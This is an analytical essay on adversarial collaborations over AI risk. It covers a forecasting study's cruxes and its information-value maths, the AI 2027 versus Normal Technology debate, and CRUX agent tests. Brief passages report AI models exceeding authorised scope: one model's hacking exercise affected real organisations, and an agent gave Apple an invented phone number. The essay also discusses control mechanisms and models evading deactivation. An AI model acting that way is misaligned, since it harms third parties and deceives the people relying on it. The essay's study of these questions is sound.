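Several participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought that better discussion might have brought the two sides closer. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with a smaller group that discussed only AI. It recruited 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity this century and 11 who saw a substantial risk, and asked them to look for events by 2030 that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

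### Who took part and how far they moved

The organizers chose the skeptics from the tournament's participants. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and stood out for their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned group, the organizers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. They then looked for other AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists who would probably put the risk above 10%.

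Participants were chosen because they disagreed, which suits a study of disagreement, but their medians do not represent superforecasters or AI experts in general. The sceptics were also below 1% after the tournament's four months of argument, so they were unlikely to change their forecasts much in these eight weeks.

Participants mainly debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent in which the two summarised each other's views and proposed cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls. The sceptics did extra reading on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British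 government research agency.

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. The concerned group's median moved as if they had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.75. The median skeptic would need evidence with a ratio of about 200 to reach the concerned group's median of 20%.

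Few of the changes came from the other side's arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who changed their views said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned that humans' record of driving related species to extinction was less bleak than they had thought. Only one credited the forum discussions, which had led them to give more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. The sixth gave no reason.

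The study had no comparison group that forecast again after eight weeks without debating. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this was an eventful period for AI, and they published each person's stated reasons for changing. Those reasons help, but people may not know what changed their minds, so even the fall from 25% to 20% is weak evidence that the debate had an effect.

The median sceptic also spent more time on the project, 80 hours against 31 for the median concerned participant. Both medians were within the three to ten hours a week that Rosenberg and colleagues had asked for, and the researchers suggest that the sceptics may be more conscientious. The difference in hours doesn't explain who moved, since the group that worked less moved more. But the concerned participants may not have examined the sceptics' case as closely as the sceptics examined theirs.

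### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The two sides might have misunderstood each other, or they might expect different events by 2030, expect different things in the longer run, or have different worldviews that extend beyond AI.

To test the first, they asked everyone at the end to list the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants reproduced the sceptics' main points: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger rests mostly on theory. The sceptics knew that their opponents feared fast progress, careless companies and the difficulty of alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

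The concerned group's own list of arguments included the claim that survival would also require many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left this out. The omission is important because the claim reverses the sceptics' reasoning about long chains of events.

Rosenberg and colleagues call these results "moderate evidence" against a failure of understanding in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they judged whether the lists matched themselves, and they concede that understanding an argument may go deeper than being able to restate it. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the other group, and some people on both sides still felt misunderstood.

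### From double crux to a measurable crux

The researchers could examine the second explanation most closely because they had asked participants for cruxes. The idea goes back to double crux, a technique the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) described in 2016. Two people who disagree about a claim look for another claim they also disagree about, where resolving it would settle the first for both of them.

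CFAR illustrates a double crux with a disagreement about school uniforms. One person supports uniforms because they make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes, and the other opposes them and thinks they don't have this effect. If each would change sides on learning they were wrong about the effect, they have found a double crux and can look for evidence on that narrower question. CFAR advises people to define their terms first, and to list their own cruxes before hearing the other person's. In the *Double Crux* chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien calls the account preliminary and tentative.

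Nobody in the 2023 study found an event that would settle the question of catastrophe for both sides. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with probabilities. For each possible crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. Their estimate of catastrophe if the event did not happen can be calculated from those two numbers and their overall estimate.

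Suppose a person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, gives an event a 30% chance, and would raise her estimate to 34% if it happened. She must then lower it to 14% if it doesn't, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20% (0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 14% = 20%). She can expect her estimate to change, even though the average of the possible changes is zero.

The value of information measures how much. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic scale, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The distance from an old estimate q to a new estimate p is

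KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

with logarithms to base 10. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is based on a scoring rule in which a forecast earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If p is right, KL is how much a person can expect to improve that score by replacing q with p. The value of information averages the distance over the two outcomes:

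value of information = P(event) × KL(estimate if it happens, estimate now) + P(no event) × KL(estimate if it does not, estimate now)

| | Probability | New estimate | Distance from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 30% | 34% | 0.0232 |
| The event does not happen | 70% | 14% | 0.0053 |
| Value of information (weighted average) | | | 0.0107 |
| Maximum: learning whether the catastrophe happens | | 100% or 0% | 0.2173 |

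The event would change this person's estimate by 14 points or by 6, depending on whether it happens, but it provides only 4.9% of the maximum possible information value. Rosenberg and colleagues found similar values for real cruxes. The median for each participant's best crux was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

For many events, learning the outcome would not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. In the study's published data, Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic with the alias Eve gives a 15% chance that AI will play a large part in major cyberattacks by 2030, but she puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not this happens.

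The value of discrimination applies the same idea to two people. Their disagreement is the sum of the KL distances in both directions, which simplifies to

D(p, q) = (p − q) × log(odds of p ÷ odds of q)

The value of discrimination is their disagreement now, minus the disagreement they can expect after learning the answer:

value of discrimination = D(now) − [P(event) × D(if it happens) + P(no event) × D(if it does not)]

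The two people usually give the event different probabilities, so the formula uses a compromise, the square root of the product of their odds. If the formula gives a positive number, the answer should bring them closer, and if it gives a negative one, the answer should drive them apart.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60%, and Bob, who puts it at 1%. Both would say 60% if someone built artificial general intelligence, but Alice is 99% sure that someone will and Bob is 99% sure that nobody will. Their disagreement is 1.28 now. It would be 0 if the technology arrived and about 1.5 if it didn't, because Bob would then lower his estimate to 0.4%. If they compromise on a 50% chance that it arrives, they can expect a disagreement of about 0.77 once they find out, which is 40% less than now. This is close to a double crux, since Alice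 and Bob disagree about whether the technology will be built but agree on the chance of catastrophe if it is.

### Why a good crux closes so little

The best real crux for bringing the sides together was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude, by the end of 2030, that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this question had the largest expected reduction in disagreement. The table shows the median pair, under their aliases.

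| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability is 22%, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is 1.0 point less than the current gap of 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues give a reduction of 1.2 points because they measure it on the logarithmic scale, where it is 5.35%, and then apply that percentage to the current gap.

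Blake's estimate hardly moves in either case, so any change in the gap comes almost entirely from Yael's. Yael would expect her estimate to stay at 22.9% on average and the gap not to narrow. The calculation predicts a narrowing only because it uses a probability of 22% where she would use 31.5%. Under the calculation, her estimate falls by an expected 1.0 point, which is that difference, 9.3%, times the 11.1 points between her two possible estimates.

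A crux can therefore close much of a gap only if the two people disagree strongly about whether the event will happen and at least one of them would change their mind a lot. Another pair came closer to this on the same question. Flint, a sceptic, gave the evaluators' finding a 1% chance, and Riley, who was concerned, gave it 55%. Resolving the question would remove 23% of their disagreement in expectation.

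If 2030 arrives and evaluators have not found these abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael would shrink. If evaluators did find them, the gap would grow. The crux that Rosenberg and colleagues found would move both people in the same direction by different amounts, so a good crux can leave opponents further apart.

They also point out that if a single question could be expected to close most of a gap, the two sides would already disagree less. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% also cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance that it will later rise above 1%.

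One skeptic found an inconsistency of this kind during the project. On a call, they guessed that events in the next seven years had perhaps a 50% chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realized that the forecast might therefore already be too low and decided to raise it tenfold. Their final figure was still only one in a million, but stating how they expected to update had exposed a flaw in their prior without any new evidence about AI.

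### What would change each side's mind

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into quick questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and four into longer questions that took about an hour each. The table gives medians for six of the questions. Each median was calculated separately, so the figures in a row need not average out as one person's estimates would.

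| Event by 2030 | Probability (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate (if yes / if no) | Sceptics' risk estimate (if yes / if no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
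| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages 4% a year or more | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The concerned participants would learn most from events connected with alignment, and the skeptics from new lethal technologies or AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The median participant in each group would learn nothing from economic growth, though people often discuss it as a sign of what AI will do. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and danger, and growth of 4% a year would not be very unusual.

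The question about alignment researchers would be expected to widen the gap between the groups by about 10%, since the researchers will probably not halve their estimates. Riley, who puts the risk at 30%, would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, would not move in either case.

These figures are rough. Each group had only 11 people, and when Rosenberg and colleagues checked the rankings by repeatedly resampling the participants, they found that chance could account for much of the order. Extra thought also changed the answers. After about ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two deadly or costly AI disasters, the second larger than the first, would raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour on the same question, the figure was 17%, lower than their initial estimate.

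People may also be poor at predicting what will change their minds. The concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but three lowered their estimates during the project because governments and the public were paying more attention. A preregistered update, like the one Christiano published before the Olympiad, at least lets readers see such a mismatch.

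Loose definitions are another problem. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong was confused by the terms of the question about replication and shutdown. On one reading, one criterion was much harder than the others and would take a team of human engineers. One sceptic expected that models might meet all the criteria "only barely". A worried participant who imagines a model resisting a powerful government and a sceptic who imagines a model that only technically meets the criteria will answer the same question differently, even if they would react identically to the same event. Rosenberg and colleagues accept this objection and say that better wording would reduce the problem but not remove it.

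### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. In a survey one participant had suggested, the sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. Participants also estimated the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or typical human well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

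| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Much of this agreement comes from the broader definition. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high, and extending the deadline to a thousand years brought the ratio down to 1.3. The wider definition matters because the sceptics found it harder to believe that AI could kill everyone than that it could do great harm. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, their median was 1%, compared with 32% in the concerned group.

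The remaining difference is largely about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would develop more slowly than software, and that societies might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely. They put the chance of this last outcome by 2100 at 20%, and the concerned group put it at 4%.

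Nobody can check a forecast for the year 3023, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well even over several decades. The similar totals do not show that either group is right about the risk, but they make it harder to describe the sceptics as people who think AI is harmless. Several sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, and one argued that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should prompt the same policies as a 25% chance.

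### Different standards of evidence

The fourth explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside machines smarter than themselves.

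Teshi, a concerned participant, said that skeptics assume success by default, while concerned people assume failure. A skeptic lists the steps that lead to extinction and multiplies their probabilities, while a concerned person does the same with the steps that lead to survival. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 3%. If survival requires five things to go right, with the same chances, the probability of extinction is 97%. Two people can therefore agree on how uncertain each step is but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what happens if a step fails.

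Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. Among the questions resolving by 2030, the sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned participants from whether alignment researchers became less worried. Most participants probably expected people whose reasoning they trusted to change their minds only for a good reason, and were not planning simply to copy them. But the median sceptic would learn nothing from alignment researchers changing their minds, so a discovery that convinced those researchers might not convince the sceptics.

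Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the group reasons that way about other subjects too. If it accepts long arguments only about AI, the commenter argued, it may be making an exception for an idea it is attached to. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, and so needs a longer argument.

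The first reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is weak. This is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the organisers had chosen sceptics who were still unconvinced after the earlier tournament. The reader also suspected AI safety researchers of bias, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right. The institute lists as open questions whether the two groups would weigh theoretical arguments differently in other debates, and whether trust in such arguments correlates with accurate forecasting. A study of the same people on an unrelated topic with known answers could test both.

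### The 2030 questions so far

Evidence on dangerous capabilities has appeared since 2023, but it is hard to match to the study's questions. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions and affected real organisations. Sceptics said they would take this kind of real-world demonstration more seriously than theory. But the incident does not by itself show that a model can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation, which the question about evaluators requires.

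The incident comes closer to another question, on whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had sought power. Autonomous hacking counts as seeking power under the question's terms, but a "yes" also requires the developer to make such an attempt. Even a clear "yes" would have left the median sceptic at 0.2%.

The superforecasters may be starting to change their views. In the institute's expert panel, they raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040, though that question was about the size of AI's effects, not how dangerous they would be. For the sceptics' crux to be met, the median superforecaster must put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more, about 13 times the 2022 median of 0.38%.

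## The authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The participants in the eight-week debate argued under aliases. A similar dispute began in public in April 2025 with two widely read essays. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a scenario in which machines soon surpass people at almost everything. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, appeared two weeks later and compares AI to electricity. The two groups have since rebutted each other, debated in person and written an essay together.

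### Two accounts of how AI changes the world

The *AI 2027* authors expect AI companies to increasingly hand their own research to AI. They think this will become recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, in which AI systems build better AI systems until they far exceed human abilities. Alexander defends this view in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He argues that it matters little if hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly, because AI companies are lightly regulated and already use their newest models. A company with a superintelligence could then use it to remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

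In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages through which AI affects society: companies improve models, companies turn them into products, users learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. The last stage can take decades. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. AI could therefore be as important as electricity and still change society gradually, which would give people many chances to steer it.

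The two sides also differ on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, and that this does not look especially hard. Alexander thinks such controls are valuable early on but would fail against a superintelligence. He compares relying on them to using a secure web connection to defend against Israel's intelligence service.

### A reply to the wrong crux

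Alexander disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, but he called the limits on AI self-improvement "our key point of disagreement" and was surprised at how little they had written about them. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had misidentified their cruxes. They had said little about self-improvement because they thought better technical design could not remove limits that lie outside the system.

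Their answer is only partly right. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. But they reject Alexander's next step, in which a much more capable AI overcomes regulation, slow institutions and the need for real-world trials. The two sides probably disagree most about whether it could do so, but nobody can test that until such an AI exists.

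The two sides also disagreed about how specific a forecast should be. Alexander complained that Narayanan and Kapoor would not commit to a date for transformative AI, and guessed from their historical analogy that they meant 50 to 100 years. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the world of 2027 would look much like that of 2025, and that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only within their opponents' worldview.

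The two sides cite different figures even for how much AI is used now. To show that AI is spreading fast, Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The questions evidently differed, so both figures may be right. But a reader who saw only one figure would get a very different impression of how far AI had spread depending on which one it was.

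Kokotajlo's record suggests that AI capabilities are easier to predict than their social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the predictions about technology in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 looks like", as eerily accurate, but those about social impacts as mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it gives an outsider some reason to trust the *AI 2027* authors more on what models will be able to do than on how those models will affect society.

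### The essay they wrote together

Narayanan and Kapoor had found moderated conversations more useful than written rebuttals, because each side could ask stupid questions and edit the result before publishing it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, took a similar approach in July 2025, when he attended a workshop with Larsen and Kapoor at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. For two days they looked for a strongly held disagreement about the near term. They found none, and wrote that they were "all quite surprised".

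Carlini then drafted an essay from his conversations with both groups. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Much of the agreement depends on a term they define carefully. "Strong AGI" means AI systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Their main points of agreement are:

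- Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology. When it automates one part of AI research, another part will hold back progress, so research will accelerate, but not dramatically.
- If strong AGI arrives within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and the world of early 2029 will probably look basically like that of 2025. AI might still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight.
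- AI will be at least as important as the internet.
- Alignment is unsolved, and AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Governments should require transparency and independent audits, and watch for rapid AI self-improvement in secret.

All five authors share wording on safety that reflects a common wish for mechanisms that would control AI even if alignment failed, but they disagree about how well these would work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to provide much of the protection, while the others expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Their agreement is therefore strongest on current systems.

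They remain far apart on the long term. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The other three gave these median dates for strong AGI:

| | When *AI 2027* appeared | When the joint essay appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

All three had moved towards their opponents' views, but they attributed this to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. The exchange made both positions much easier to understand, but there is no sign that it made either more accurate.

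### Agreement about the next few years

An event can be an early crux only if the two sides give it different probabilities. The joint essay contains few such events for the 2020s, so readers may learn little over the next few years about whom to trust.

Some of the shared forecasts already look too cautious. The authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would match or beat expert humans on the benchmarks that companies reported for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They added that this could be true even of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that ARC Prize launched in March 2026. At launch, people could solve all of its puzzles, while the leading models scored below 1%. By November, ARC Prize had verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted to the company's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. The forecast was broadly right, but it can't be given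 a Brier score because "possible" is not a probability.

The two sides had also said in advance that they would interpret benchmark saturation differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmark tasks represent real work poorly, so a perfect score does not mean that AI can do the corresponding job. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap but considers it smaller, and treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

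All five also expected that in early 2029 AI would be unable to discover new science independently. By August 2026, models could solve important open problems in mathematics, as the forecaster Robert de Neufville notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). If mathematics counts as science, both camps underestimated AI, and their joint authorship did not protect readers from the shared mistake.

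The two sides also agree less than they appear to, because people can expect the same outcome with different confidence. The *AI 2027* team wrote that they agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029. Suppose they give its arrival by then a 40% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor give it 2%. If it did not arrive, the result would favour Narayanan and Kapoor by a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, while its arrival would favour the *AI 2027* team by 20. If both sides had given probabilities for their shared forecasts, readers could have worked out how much evidence each outcome would provide.

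### Why new data may not help

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a CSET workshop in July 2025, very probably the same one. It brought together people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society to discuss the automation of AI research. Participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to superintelligence, and the other slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important tasks. They often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation works:

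- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and human involvement falls towards zero.
- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share, but each improvement yields too little to sustain the acceleration.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI automates some tasks but not others, and the remaining tasks limit the overall speed.
- **Expanding pie:** AI automates tasks, but researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of human work.

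Toner and colleagues conclude that it will be difficult to choose between the two groups' views from evidence alone before the outcome is known, because each group can use its assumptions to explain away contrary evidence. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress sees a basic limit, while someone who expects fast progress blames poor software tools that developers will soon fix. If AI automates more research tasks each year, the person who expects fast progress sees progress building on itself. The person who expects slow progress replies that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so AI is only approaching the next bottleneck more quickly. If nobody has seen a bottleneck, it may not exist, or it may not have begun to matter.

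Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science, shows how the same measurement can fit both views:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not automated + share automated ÷ speed-up on that share)

If AI does half the work almost instantly, research goes at most twice as fast, however good the AI becomes at that half. If AI makes 60% of the work six times faster, research also goes twice as fast, since 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5. Better AI could then raise the speed-up to at most 2.5 times, unless the automated share also grew. A doubling might therefore be the limit or the start of a much larger acceleration.

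METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine how METR arrived at the figure.

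Both camps' writings already offered a way to interpret such a result. In the model behind *AI 2027*, progress is continuous and speeds up as AI takes over research, so a doubling is roughly what one would expect early on. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so faster progress inside a company is weak evidence about its effects outside. Five days after METR published its estimate, they and Rishi Bommasani wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so it does not contradict them.

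The joint essay offers little help here because its authors expected research to accelerate "but not dramatically" before strong AGI and did not define "dramatically". If they had named a threshold, such as a tripling, METR's estimate would have been evidence for or against that expectation.

Toner and colleagues name some measurements that could help. One is sample efficiency, or how little data an AI system needs to learn a new task. Alexander had raised the same issue, noting that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took two decades. If AI systems need less and less data as they do more AI research, they should spread to other fields faster, as *AI 2027* predicts. If they still need large amounts of real-world data for each new field, people outside AI companies will have more time to respond.

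### CRUX and its predictions

Since then, Narayanan and Kapoor have begun to collect their own evidence. In Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues' *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, they introduced CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). Its 17 members come from universities, government, industry and nonprofits, and have a range of expectations about AI. They include Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who helped organise the CSET workshop. Kokotajlo joined conversations that informed the project, but none of the *AI 2027* authors is a member, so CRUX is not an adversarial collaboration.

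CRUX gives an AI agent one long, messy task at a time and closely studies what the agent does. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on, so benchmark scores can overstate what AI can do. They also think benchmarks can understate AI's abilities, for example when a security check on a website stops an agent that could have done the task.

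In the first test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later. The agent needed one avoidable human intervention because it could not find login details it already had. It also gave Apple an invented phone number. The run cost about $1,000, but only about $25 of that went to building and submitting the app. Kapoor and colleagues reported no forecasts from before the run. This is a real omission in a project about updating expectations, because nobody can tell whose expectations were wrong.

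They corrected it in the second test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The core team of Kapoor, Narayanan, Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz and Stephan Rabanser took research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer each question and write a paper, and asked the human authors to grade the results. Twelve collaborators recorded what they expected beforehand.

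| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will the human authors rate the paper "weak accept" or better? | Median 30% | No: one "reject", one "strong reject" |
| Will the agent take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not? | 10 of 12 said yes, 2 "it depends" | Yes: both dropped ideas after small, weak experiments |
| Will it get stuck in a loop of unresolvable errors? | 9 of 11 said yes | No: it needed help with only one software bug |
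| Will it report results selectively? | 7 of 11 said yes | No sign of it in the logs |
| Will it make obvious formatting errors? | 7 of 11 said yes | Yes: both papers exceeded the page limit |

The forecasters were right that the agents would lack judgment but too pessimistic about their engineering. The agents rented and repaired computing hardware, ran hundreds of experiments and abandoned attractive claims that their own tests contradicted. But when their first ideas failed, they narrowed their claims instead of finding a new approach. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Without the survey, the team could easily have said that everyone expected these results.

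In the survey, 11 of the 12 also said in advance that better supporting software would, or might, turn a failure into at least a moderate success. Anyone who believes this should learn little from a failure. The team therefore repeated one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its Codex software, and saw many of the same problems. This was a good use of a recorded expectation, because the team tested a possible excuse for failure.

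The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. They listed choices that this view might have affected, such as the research questions and their description of the failures as a lack of creativity. Some coauthors blamed faulty reasoning or "epistemic lock-in" instead. The team released the reviews, survey answers and logs so that readers could check. Listing the choices is more useful than only stating a position because it shows readers which decisions to examine, but the team did not quantify its prior.

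The study has weaknesses that the disclosure only partly covers. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had written competing ones. Two of them, David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris, had also answered the survey, so they were grading an outcome they had forecast. The sample was five runs, including two pilots, on two research questions. Anthropic had deliberately limited its strongest model's abilities in AI research, so the team could not test the company's best work, and stronger models have come out since.

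The result may not show which camp is right either. A reader of the joint essay had asked what would follow if AI automated 60% to 70% of AI research tasks, including the engineering, while people still supplied the creative ideas. The CRUX agents came close to this. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to the judgment the agents lacked, while Kokotajlo and his coauthors can treat it as the next thing AI will learn. The core team has invited adversarial collaborations on later studies, in which both sides could write down how they would interpret a success or another failure.

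### Can AI outperform human forecasters?

The two sides did publish different expectations on one subject, forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance and that skilled teams have already removed most of the rest. Alexander agreed that forecasting was a well-chosen example, but he saw no reason why the limit should be at the human level. He suggested that someone writing in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits.

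In July 2026, Alexander declared in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI had beaten human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute followed with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported results from the institute's running comparison of the two. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and one from Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above their median on questions taken from forecasting platforms. An earlier post from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had extrapolated overall parity for November 2026, so parity likely came a few months early.

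Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the institute's comparison in *Not So Fast*. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so AI systems were being compared with a fixed set of human forecasts. Those superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated, although teamwork and updating improve forecasts. Some of the questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, were unlike the problems Good Judgment's clients bring. The company also suspected that AI systems copied the markets, because the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers can check each of these points. The institute had warned that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new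 superforecaster round for the autumn.

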